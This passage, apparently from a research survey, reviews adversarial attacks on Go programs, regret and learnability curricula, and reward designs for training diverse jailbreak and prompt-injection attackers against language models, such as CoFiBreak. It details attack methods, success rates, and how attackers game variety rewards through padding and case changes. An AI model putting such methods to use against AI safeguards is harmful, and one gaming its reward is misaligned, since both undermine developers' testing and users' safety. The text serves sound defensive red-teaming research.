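A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts that it will win with more than 99% confidence until just before the capture. Although the attacker loses to human amateurs, it won every game against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 96% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

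KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a defended version that used only 32 visits. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against a defended version using 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness arose because convolutional networks tend to judge the board one area at a time.

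| Defender | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no training against rings | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
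| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, but none of them removed the weakness. The separately trained attacker in the table hardly ever beat the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits, and attacks on defended programs generally needed more computation to reach the same win rate. But the vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never played against it.

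During the nine rounds, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker usually found another ring that worked. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but people find all of them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general.

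As with mode collapse in language models, training didn't reward the attackers for finding a different attack once a ring attack won. The one clearly different attack in the table, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, came from an attacker that started from an early checkpoint instead of a finished ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues chose this starting point to encourage exploration, but it isn't a reliable remedy, because the separately trained attacker started from the same checkpoint and learned to capture rings. They conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that a robust Go program may need a much larger and more varied set of attacks. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

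### When an absurd attack exposes a real flaw

An attacker that looks like a failed training run, such as a robot lying on the ground or a Go player that loses to amateurs, can still expose a real flaw in its opponent. The best evidence for this in Go is that the ring attack works outside the setting in which the attacker learned it. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

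The passing attack is a weaker case. It is legal under the rules KataGo was trained on, but people usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting points. One simple change to the program also stopped it. A developer who cares only about games under human rules could reasonably ignore it.

Whether an attack looks sensible is therefore a poor test of its value. It matters more whether a real adversary could make the same moves and whether the resulting failure does harm. Losing the game is the failure that a Go program's developer wants to prevent, whereas developers testing a chatbot are often not looking for gibberish.

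This also counts against keeping attackers too close to normal behaviour. Gleave's and Wang's attackers both started from random networks, which Wang and colleagues chose partly to encourage a search for weaknesses instead of ordinary good play. A strong KL penalty towards a normal opponent would probably have stopped Gleave's attacker from lying on the ground. There is more reason to be cautious about strange attacks on language models, because they may have fooled the judge and not the defender.

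### Rewarding the gap between two players

The attackers discussed so far could only play against the defender. An attacker that designs the defender's task can win more easily by making the task impossible. For example, a maze designer can wall off the goal, so that the defender fails every time and learns nothing.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solve this by adding a second player. Their method, PAIRED, trains a designer, a protagonist (the agent that the developer wants to improve) and an antagonist. The designer creates a task θ, both players attempt it, and the designer earns the regret:

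regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

Here U is the reward that a player collects on the task. By definition, regret compares the protagonist with the best possible player, and the antagonist stands in for that player. The antagonist trains to increase the regret, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. To make the estimate less noisy, each player attempts the task several times, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's highest.

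Suppose the designer can choose between a sealed maze and a long but solvable one, and a player earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Using average success for both players gives:

| | Sealed maze | Long maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's success rate | 0% | 80% |
| Weaker player's success rate | 0% | 20% |
| Reward for a purely hostile designer | 0 | −0.2 |
| Reward for a designer paid by regret | 0 | 0.6 |

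The hostile designer's reward is the negative of the weaker player's success, so it always picks the sealed maze. The designer rewarded for regret picks the long maze, because the sealed one gives it no reward. If the weaker player improves to 80%, the long maze gives no reward either, and the designer has to find a new maze.

Rewarding the designer for regret can also put the tasks in a useful order. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, a player that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist earns 0.91 for a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 for one that takes 200. If the protagonist fails both, the 25-step maze has the higher regret. The designer therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve.

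Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. On one labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a hostile designer and none for agents trained on random mazes. On another hard maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. In a separate test, a hostile designer that could apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot drove the robot's reward to zero once Dennis and colleagues stopped limiting the designer's strength.

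PAIRED also has a performance guarantee for the protagonist. The designer and the antagonist act as one player in a zero-sum game, trying to maximize the protagonist's regret while the protagonist tries to minimize it. If the game reaches equilibrium and the designer and antagonist coordinate perfectly, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can make it. Without perfect coordination, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which means little if the antagonist is weak. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the designer can't help the protagonist improve any further.

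In red teaming, regret would reward an attack that breaks one defender but not a stronger one. This would exclude requests that no defender could handle well, such as a prompt equally likely to be harmful or innocent, and any flaw that both defenders share. For example, the ring attack, which people have used to beat several Go programs, would get little reward if both defenders were among those programs. Regret therefore seems better suited to producing training data than to finding the worst a defender will do.

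### Tasks that the defender solves only sometimes

Exact regret can almost never be calculated, because that requires the best possible player for every task. Many later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the learner's own predictions of how well it would do. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the robot never solved to levels it always solved. One estimate was unrelated to whether the robot solved a level only some of the time, and rose slightly with its success rate. The other was somewhat better but so noisy that it often led to the selection of levels the robot had already mastered. Agents were therefore spending much of their training on tasks from which they had little left to learn.

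Rutherford and colleagues instead choose levels by learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance of getting a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. Learnability is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. When rewards are 0 or 1, learnability is also the variance of the reward, the square of the standard deviation in GRPO's formula.

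The method tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on a mix of these and new random levels before choosing again. The evaluation used the solvable levels, out of 10,000, where each agent did worst. The method beat the existing ones in all four settings tested, which included mazes and robot navigation.

Regret itself did better in this test than the estimates of it. When Rutherford and colleagues used only levels they knew to be solvable, the agent's failure rate was a close substitute for true regret and worked about as well as learnability. Without that restriction, failure rate did badly because it favoured unsolvable levels, as a hostile designer would. Training can stall even with exact regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent's worst-case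 regret is as low as it can go, the designer keeps choosing levels on which no further reduction is possible. The agent then stops learning, even if it could still improve on other levels.

Rewarding an attacker for learnability instead of success changes which attack it settles on. The three families of attack described earlier succeeded 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, so an attacker rewarded for success settles on the third. Their learnability is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so an attacker rewarded for learnability would settle on the second. It would still repeat itself, because one family earns more reward than the others. But if the defender learned to resist that family more than 90% of the time, the other two would earn more, and the attacker would have an incentive to switch.

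An attack that always works has a learnability of zero, so learnability is an unsuitable objective for measuring the worst case, although a defender trained with GRPO couldn't learn from such an attack anyway. Rutherford and colleagues note that their method applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and that random generation may rarely produce a valid task when the range of possible tasks is vast. Both limits matter for text, where answers can be partly harmful and random strings are almost never attacks.

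### Little use in red teaming so far

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 trains an attacker against a language model on regret or learnability, although several projects come close. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) used learnability to choose questions for training language models to reason, and reached higher accuracy in as little as a third of the training steps. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) rewards a prompt writer for estimated regret, but the prompts are for general alignment training, not attacks.

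The red-teaming system *Auto-RT* (2025) also tests attacks on a deliberately weakened copy of the defender. Like PAIRED, it uses two players, but it does so to give the attacker some reward to learn from while the real defender still resists nearly everything. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) met the same problem with an attacker first trained against the weaker GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.6-Luna then blocked nearly all its attacks, leaving it almost nothing to learn from until the researchers added a defender of intermediate strength. In effect, they were choosing defenders to suit the attacker's ability. Selecting for learnability would instead mean choosing attacks that are suitably difficult for the defender.

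The closest example of using regret to find failures comes from simulated football. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) repeatedly alters match situations and looks for those in which a trained team does much worse than a reference team. It keeps the situations with the highest regret in an archive divided by type, because a search guided by regret alone could keep returning the same mistake.

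## How can variety be written into the reward?

A developer can add a variety score to the success score, multiply the two, or reward variety only in attacks that already succeed. The choice matters most for unusual attacks that don't work, because some combinations reward them. Every design needs a way to measure variety, and attackers have learned to raise the measurement without trying a new strategy.

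### Three attacks under three rewards

Let S be a score for how fully the defender complied with the attack's intent, and N the attack's novelty, both between 0 and 1. Novelty is usually one minus the attack's similarity to other attacks, so an exact copy has a novelty of 0. Suppose the attacker has three attacks with the same intent: a familiar one that works very well, a less familiar one that works fairly well, and a strange one that hardly works. The thresholded reward adds N only if S is above 0.45.

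| Attack | S | N | Added: S + N | Multiplied: S × N | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Less familiar | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| Strange | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The added reward ranks the strange attack first, although the defender barely complies with it. A developer could give novelty a smaller weight λ, so that the reward is S + λN, but λ would have to fall in the narrow range between 0.75 and 0.8 for the less familiar attack to rank first. Below that range the familiar attack earns the most, and above it the strange one does.

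Multiplying the two scores ranks the less familiar attack first without needing a weight, because a low score on either one pulls down the product. It still ranks the strange attack above the familiar one, even though the familiar one works far better. The thresholded reward ranks the strange attack last.

These rankings change during training because an attack's novelty depends on what else the attacker writes. As an attack becomes common, its novelty falls and another attack starts to earn a higher reward. A variety reward can therefore counteract the collapse that a success-only reward produces, as long as N measures a difference the developer cares about.

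### Bonuses and constraints

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, uses the added form. In outline, its reward is

R = S + λ₁N₁ + λ₂N₂ + …

where each N is lower for attacks that resemble earlier ones, and each λ sets the weight of that term.

Beutel and colleagues tested this reward against GPT-4 Turbo, using OpenAI's moderation classifier as the judge. Over three runs, an average of 69% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 96% for an attacker rewarded only for success and brevity. The average embedding distance between attacks rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Results varied by 42 percentage points between runs, and the success rate was high on the first attempt at a goal but dropped on later ones. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found them fairly uniform despite the greater embedding distance.

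DiveR-CT, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, turns the problem round. It maximises variety subject to a threshold on harm. In its simplest form, such an objective is

maximise E[N] subject to E[S] ≥ τ

where τ is the required level of success. An attacker that has reached τ gains nothing from more success, so it has no reason to abandon a fairly good attack for a slightly better one. A standard way to train under a constraint is to use the reward N + μ(S − τ), raising μ whenever average success is below τ and lowering it when success is above. The result is an added reward whose weight adjusts itself, which removes the need to find a narrow range by hand.

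However, a constraint on average success doesn't require every attack to work. With τ = 0.45 in the example above, the attacker does best by using the less familiar attack 62.5% of the time and the strange one, which barely works, 37.5% of the time. Its average success is then exactly 0.45, and its average novelty is 0.69, compared with 0.5 from the less familiar attack alone.

Neither of these attackers is given a specific harmful goal. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoFiBreak* that such methods choose what to attack as part of the search, so their variety scores mix changes of topic with changes of technique. An attacker could raise its score by using one trick on many subjects. A developer who wants many ways of achieving the same harmful goal needs to set that goal first, then measure variety among the attacks that pursue it.

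### Multiplying the rewards

Beutel and colleagues give their attacker a goal and have it write a sequence of attacks on that goal. Before each new attempt, the attacker sees its earlier attacks and whether they worked. The reward is

R = R_success × R_match × R_style × R_length

- **R_success** comes from a language model that answers a yes-or-no question written for the goal, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. The score is the probability of "yes". For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues average this with the moderation classifier's score.
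- **R_match** is the similarity between the attack and an example attack for the same goal. The examples rarely work, but a language model or an existing dataset supplies a wide range of them, so staying close to them keeps attacks on different goals apart. This term applies only to the first attack in a sequence.
- **R_style** is one minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the sequence. It applies from the second attack onwards.
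- **R_length** falls as attacks get longer.

Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the reward terms was the most effective way to stop the attacker from giving up on one of these aims. But if one factor is near zero, the whole reward is too, which leaves the attacker with little to learn from. They therefore keep R_length between 0.5 and 1.

The style term needs a further step, because two attacks on the same goal share a subject and so have similar embeddings whatever their technique. Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and find the subspace they span, which should mostly represent subject matter. If P is the projection onto that subspace and φ(p) the embedding of attack p, then

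φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

and the style term compares only these remainders.

The table gives their jailbreak results, averaged over ten attacks per goal and, for the trained attackers, over three runs. Higher distances mean more variety.

| Attacker | Attacks that succeed | Overall distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown an example attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
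| Curiosity bonuses | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Success × match, trained on single attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Sequences of attacks, overall distance rewarded | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Sequences of attacks, style distance rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method produced almost ten times as much style variety as the success-only attacker, but its success rate was 17 points lower. In this table, an attack counts as successful if the moderation classifier flags the reply for anything. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply achieved the specific goal, the success rate was 3% for the attackers trained on sequences and 15% for the one trained on single attacks.

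The averaging inside R_success, the one component of the product that adds rewards together, probably explains this. An attacker can earn half of the R_success score from the moderation classifier alone, and Beutel and colleagues observed that their attackers often did so and largely ignored the goal.

Prompt injections have no general classifier, so the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded on 35% of attacks with a style distance of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 for the attacker trained on single attacks, but these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The experiment showed more clearly that attackers trained on sequences produced more varied attacks with each further attempt at a goal. The attacker trained on single attacks did not, even though it was also instructed to try something different each time.

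### Rewarding variety only above a threshold

CoFiBreak, which Song and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and Simon Fraser University, applies the threshold to each attack separately. Its attacker is a Llama 3.1 8B model that reads an intent and writes the user's side of a whole conversation in advance, typically five turns. It trains against another Llama 3.1 8B as the defender. For each intent, the attacker writes 28 conversations, which form one GRPO group.

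GPT-4.1-mini judges the defender's last reply on how well it matches the intent (a), how harmful its compliance is (κ) and how detailed it is (δ), each from 0 to 1. The success score is

S = a(κ + δ)/2

which has the same form as the attack reward in AdvGRPO. An attack becomes eligible for variety rewards if S is above 0.45 and the output has the right format. Its total advantage is then

A = A_success + 0.7 A_strategy + 0.21 A_group + 0.21 A_history

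where the last three terms are zero for every ineligible attack. Like AdvGRPO, CoFiBreak standardises each term separately before adding them.

**Rare strategies.** A judge model reads each turn and lists which of seven broad strategies it uses, such as gradual escalation, role-play or encoding. A turn may have several labels or none. For each label the judge must quote a passage from the turn as evidence, and a program discards labels whose quotation isn't there. Let p_ik be the share of attack i's labels that belong to strategy k, and let p̄_k be the average share among the eligible attacks. The strategy reward is

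R_strategy(i) = −Σ p_ik log p̄_k − 0.3 × (−Σ p_ik log p_ik)

with both sums over the strategies k. The first part is large when an attack uses strategies that the rest of the group neglects. The second part takes something away from attacks that spread themselves over many strategies.

Suppose four attacks pass the threshold, three using only role-play and one using only escalation. The average shares are 0.75 for role-play and 0.25 for escalation. Each role-play attack earns −log 0.75, or about 0.29, and the escalation attack earns −log 0.25, or about 1.39. Standardising these rewards gives −0.58 and +1.73, and multiplying by the weight of 0.7 gives −0.40 and +1.21. If the four attacks worked equally well, the update would favour escalation.

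With GRPO, the variety reward has to differ between attacks in the same group. Measuring the variety of the whole group and giving every attack that score would be simpler, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the shared score would cancel out.

When every attack uses one strategy, the average of the strategy reward is the entropy of the strategy shares. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it doesn't reward new wordings, because it counts only the labels. Without the threshold and the standardisation, the attacker would be maximising Σ p_k s_k + λH(p), where s_k is the success rate of strategy k, λ is the weight and H is the entropy. The solution is

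p_k ∝ exp(s_k / λ)

This is the earlier formula for the KL penalty with the reference model removed. With λ = 0.5, the three families that succeed 10%, 50% and 90% of the time get shares of 12%, 27% and 61%, and the average success rate is 69%. A KL penalty of the same weight gave an average of only 20%, because it preserved the untrained attacker's bias toward the family that succeeds 10% of the time.

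**Distance without the intent.** An attacker could satisfy the strategy reward and still reuse one persona and one output format within each strategy. The other two terms therefore compare embeddings of the full text. Like Beutel and colleagues, Song and colleagues first remove the intent, which influences the embeddings much more than the strategy does. They use LEACE, a method that changes the embeddings just enough that no linear classifier can tell which intent an attack was pursuing. If v_i is the resulting embedding of attack i, scaled to length 1, the group term is

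R_group(i) = 1 − max cos(v_i, v_j)

where j ranges over the other eligible attacks on the same intent. Since only the nearest neighbour counts, one near-copy in the group is enough to lose most of this reward. R_history is one minus the average similarity to the 16 nearest attacks from the last 15 training steps, which discourages the attacker from using one template for every intent.

LEACE may not remove non-linear traces of the intent. The attacker's style also changes as it trains, so Song and colleagues update the removal every 20 steps with a simpler projection and empty the store of past attacks each time.

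Because of the threshold, a common attack that scores 0.46 can have a lower total advantage than one that scores 0.44. Each variety advantage averages zero among the eligible attacks, so some of them, like the role-play attacks above, must receive a negative value. An attack that just misses the threshold receives a variety advantage of zero.

### What CoFiBreak achieved

The most useful comparison is with SEMA, an attacker trained from the same base model with the same kind of success reward but no variety terms. Song and colleagues also tested TROJail, a trained attacker and the most varied baseline, and Crescendo, in which an untrained GPT-4o escalates a conversation step by step. They measured variety as the average distance between attacks after removing the intent. The success rates below are ASR@10.

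| Benchmark and measure | CoFiBreak | SEMA | TROJail | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 97.1% | 65.8% | 85.8% |
| AdvBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.0% | 24.4% | 11.0% | 36.0% |
| AdvBench, GPT-5-mini | 20.0% | 26.9% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| AdvBench, variety | 0.363 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 98.1% | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| HarmBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% | 40.9% |
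| HarmBench, GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 23.3% | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| HarmBench, variety | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.366 | 0.316 |

On AdvBench, CoFiBreak's variety score was 2.1 times that of SEMA, the baseline with the highest success rate against Llama, and CoFiBreak succeeded slightly more often. However, CoFiBreak's training set included 416 of the 520 AdvBench intents, so HarmBench is a fairer test. On HarmBench, both attackers had a 98.1% success rate against Llama, and CoFiBreak's variety score was 1.8 times SEMA's.

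The variety score is close to the quantity that CoFiBreak is rewarded for increasing, although Song and colleagues computed the score with a different embedding model. They also measured distances between attacks on the same AdvBench intent without removing anything. CoFiBreak scored 0.274 and SEMA 0.103. Three attackers that prompt a language model without training it (GOAT, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo) scored between 0.266 and 0.269. CoFiBreak's attacks are about as varied as theirs by this measure, and much more successful. CoFiBreak also found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies that worked on newer models as SEMA did.

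Song and colleagues trained only against Llama, then sent the attacks unchanged to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini. Variety should help here, since a trick that works on one model may fail on another. CoFiBreak's advantage against Claude can't come entirely from spreading ten attempts over more strategies, because its ASR@1 on AdvBench was also much higher, at 27.9% compared with SEMA's 4.4%. But SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench, and the two were nearly level against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

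### What the threshold and the weights do

Song and colleagues retrained CoFiBreak with parts of the reward removed or changed. They tested each version on 30 HarmBench intents, with five attacks per intent, and measured variety by the plain distance within each intent.

| Version | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, threshold 0.45 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| Threshold 0 | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
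| Threshold 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |
| No strategy term | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No embedding terms | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Intent left in the embeddings | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |

Removing the threshold had the largest effect on success. ASR@1 fell from 66.7% to 41.3% while variety rose from 0.259 to 0.321, as one would expect if the attacker was earning novelty reward for attacks that didn't work. Most of the other differences in success are too small to interpret, because sampling alone can produce gaps of about ten points with 150 attacks per version, and Song and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The variety figures suggest that the embedding terms contribute more than the strategy term, but variety is measured by embedding distance, which favours those terms.

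Another experiment scaled all the variety weights together, with the strategy weight at m and the two embedding weights at 0.3m. The main version uses m = 0.7.

| m | ASR@5 | Intents broken, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 30 |
| 0.7 | 93.3% | 28 |
| 1.5 | 73.3% | 22 |

Moderate weights therefore reduced success only slightly, and the clear losses came above m = 1. The threshold doesn't prevent those losses, because an attack that scores 0.5 is as eligible for variety rewards as one that scores 1.0. A heavy weight can so push the attacker towards strange attacks that only just qualify, and small variations on these will often fail to qualify.

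One comparison between these experiments weakens the case for the threshold. With the threshold, a strategy weight of 1.0 and a group weight of 0.4, the attacker reached a variety of 0.321 and an ASR@1 of 36.0%. The version without a threshold reached the same variety with an ASR@1 of 41.3%. The threshold keeps the success rate higher when the weights stay the same, but it may do so largely by making the variety rewards count for less. Testing this would require training attackers without the threshold at several smaller weights and checking whether any of them matches CoFiBreak on both measures.

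The right weights also depend on the attacker. With the same weights, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker had an ASR@1 of 44% and a variety of 0.224, while a 14-billion-parameter one had an ASR@1 of 78% and a variety of 0.193. Developers who move to a stronger attacker will probably need to raise the variety weights to keep its attacks as varied.

### A variety term that sometimes ruined training

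Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA added a variety term to the reward for the attacker whose training prompts already specify an example and a disguise. Before training, they had Qwen3-8B write attacks for all the training prompts. During training, the attacker received more reward when its attacks had a low average similarity to this fixed set. They weighted the variety and success rewards equally.

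In one setting, with Qwen3-8B as defender and judge, the term slightly reduced success on the goals used in training but raised it on new goals. The successful attacks also became more varied, even compared with the untrained model's. If the result holds up, variety helps an attacker generalise, perhaps because an attacker with several techniques is more likely to have one that suits a new goal.

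The other run failed. Padmakumar and colleagues added the same term to the settings that had worked best without it, which used Gemma 3 12B as defender and judge and three passes through the data instead of one. The attacker became almost useless, even on its training goals. They call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that other weights might prevent it. The size of the rewards may have contributed. In these runs, as they describe them, a success earned only 0.2 more than a failure, so a modest gain in dissimilarity could outweigh it. That can't be the full explanation, since the run that went well used the same values. Each result comes from a single run.

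Another weakness is that the design compares attacks only with the untrained model's output, so an attacker could earn the maximum variety reward by writing the same attack every time, as long as that attack was far from the whole reference set. The detailed prompts may have prevented this. With vaguer prompts, a developer would be safer comparing attacks with the attacker's own recent output, as CoFiBreak does.

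### How attackers game variety rewards

An attack's embedding depends on its whole text, including parts that don't contribute to the attack. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker could easily look more varied by adding arbitrary text, so their reward includes a length term. They also consider short attacks more valuable because real people are more likely to stumble on them.

Padding can make copies of one attack score as novel, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the embedding of a padded attack is an equal mix of the attack's vector and a vector for the padding, and that different paddings have unrelated vectors. Without padding, two copies of one attack have a similarity of 1 and so a novelty of 0. With different padding, both values are 0.5. If the padded attack still works, neither multiplication nor a threshold reduces the reward for padding.

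Attackers can also raise their variety scores without padding. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) highlights a finding from RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker published in 2025. Attackers trained with variety rewards raised their scores by changing the case of letters and adding irrelevant prefixes. A length penalty would catch long prefixes but not changes of case.

Strategy labels are harder to game this way, because changing the capitalization of a role-play attack doesn't make it an escalation attack. But CoFiBreak allows several labels per turn, so that an attack can add a neglected strategy while keeping the one that works. The attacker could therefore earn the reward by adding a sentence in a rare style that contributes nothing to the attack, since the judge only checks that the sentence is there. Retrying the attack without the sentence would test whether it helped, but would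 require more calls to the defender.

Attack conversations can keep following the same plan under a reward meant to discourage templates, because embeddings may register a change of topic or persona more strongly than the order of the steps. The conversations that Song and colleagues print give some reason for concern about this. All five shown in full begin with the user claiming to be writing something and end with a request to assemble or rework the earlier material. In four of them, the user asks in the second turn what a term means. One that succeeded against GPT-5-mini repeats an invented word in three of its five turns. These are a few chosen examples, and excerpts from other conversations do show different personas and formats.

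In other studies too, people who read the attacks found less variety than the scores indicated. Beutel and colleagues saw little variety in the curiosity-driven attacks, and Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't identify anything new in the attacks their variety term produced, although the measured distances had grown.

### Rewarding new techniques directly

Google has apparently moved away from rewarding differences in text. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), say the company rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than new wordings.

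They also cite a result from Google in which a general search missed an effective attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an unrestricted attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique in every scenario, so it evidently didn't explore the technique enough to discover how well it worked.

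A reward for new techniques needs a way to decide what counts as new. CoFiBreak uses a fixed list of seven strategies, which makes novelty easy to check but gives the attacker no credit for strategies outside the list. Song and colleagues suggest grouping attacks automatically during training instead, though they expect this could make training less stable. ReTA, a 2026 method for generating training data for defenders, rewards injections that fit known patterns poorly, which leaves room for unlisted techniques but could also favour nonsense. Google hasn't published its list of techniques or how many its attacker found, so outsiders can't yet tell whether its reward avoids these problems.

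## Can an attacker learn to sample all failures instead of the best one?

An attacker can learn to sample many different failures, but every method researchers have tested either needs a lot of compute or is inaccurate about how common each failure is. Accuracy matters when a developer wants to know which failures users are likely to meet. A developer who only wants an example of each kind of failure can use a simpler method, which sorts attacks into a grid by kind and keeps the best one in each cell.

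### Three aims in testing aircraft and cars

Engineers who test aircraft software and self-driving cars faced this choice before language-model researchers did. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers their methods. The engineers run a system in a simulator, where disturbances x, such as wind, sensor noise and other drivers, follow a probability model p(x). They look for disturbances that make the system fail.

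Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as finding any disturbance that causes a failure. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing disturbance with the highest p(x). A more ambitious aim is to sample from the whole failure distribution, which Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write as

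p_F(x) = f(x) p(x) / μ

Here f(x) is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is the total probability of failure.

Suppose a simulated car crashes in 22 scenarios:

| Kind of crash | Scenarios | Probability of each | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming car swerves at full speed | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.04% |
| Glare hides a pedestrian | 1 | 0.04% | 17% |
| A cyclist turns without signalling, at one of 20 angles | 20 | 0.01% | 83% |

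Falsification may return any of the 22 failures, and a version that looks for the most violent crash will return the swerving car. The single most likely failure is the hidden pedestrian. A sampler of the failure distribution returns a cyclist failure five times in six, so an engineer who saw its output would fix the cyclist problem first.

The most likely failure also depends on how finely the engineer divides the scenarios. If the 20 angles counted as one scenario, the cyclist would become the most likely failure, even though its share of the crashes would still be 83%. This problem is worse in text, where one strategy can have thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability.

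Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. For ACAS X, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues looked for likely failures because unlikely ones can almost always be found. For example, a driver can hardly avoid a car that swerves into their lane at the last moment. At each time step, the attacker chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the failing sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

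*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) observes that falsification methods also tend to collapse onto one kind of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to sample failures of simulated robots. The model covered more kinds of failure and needed fewer simulations.

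The aims also need different measurements. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) measures falsification by the share of trials that end in failure, and most-likely failure analysis by the probability of the failure it finds. An attack success rate is the first kind of measure, so it can't show whether the attacker has found the likely failures or all of them.

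### Attackers that sample in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models*, trained attackers this way. The reward for a prompt x is

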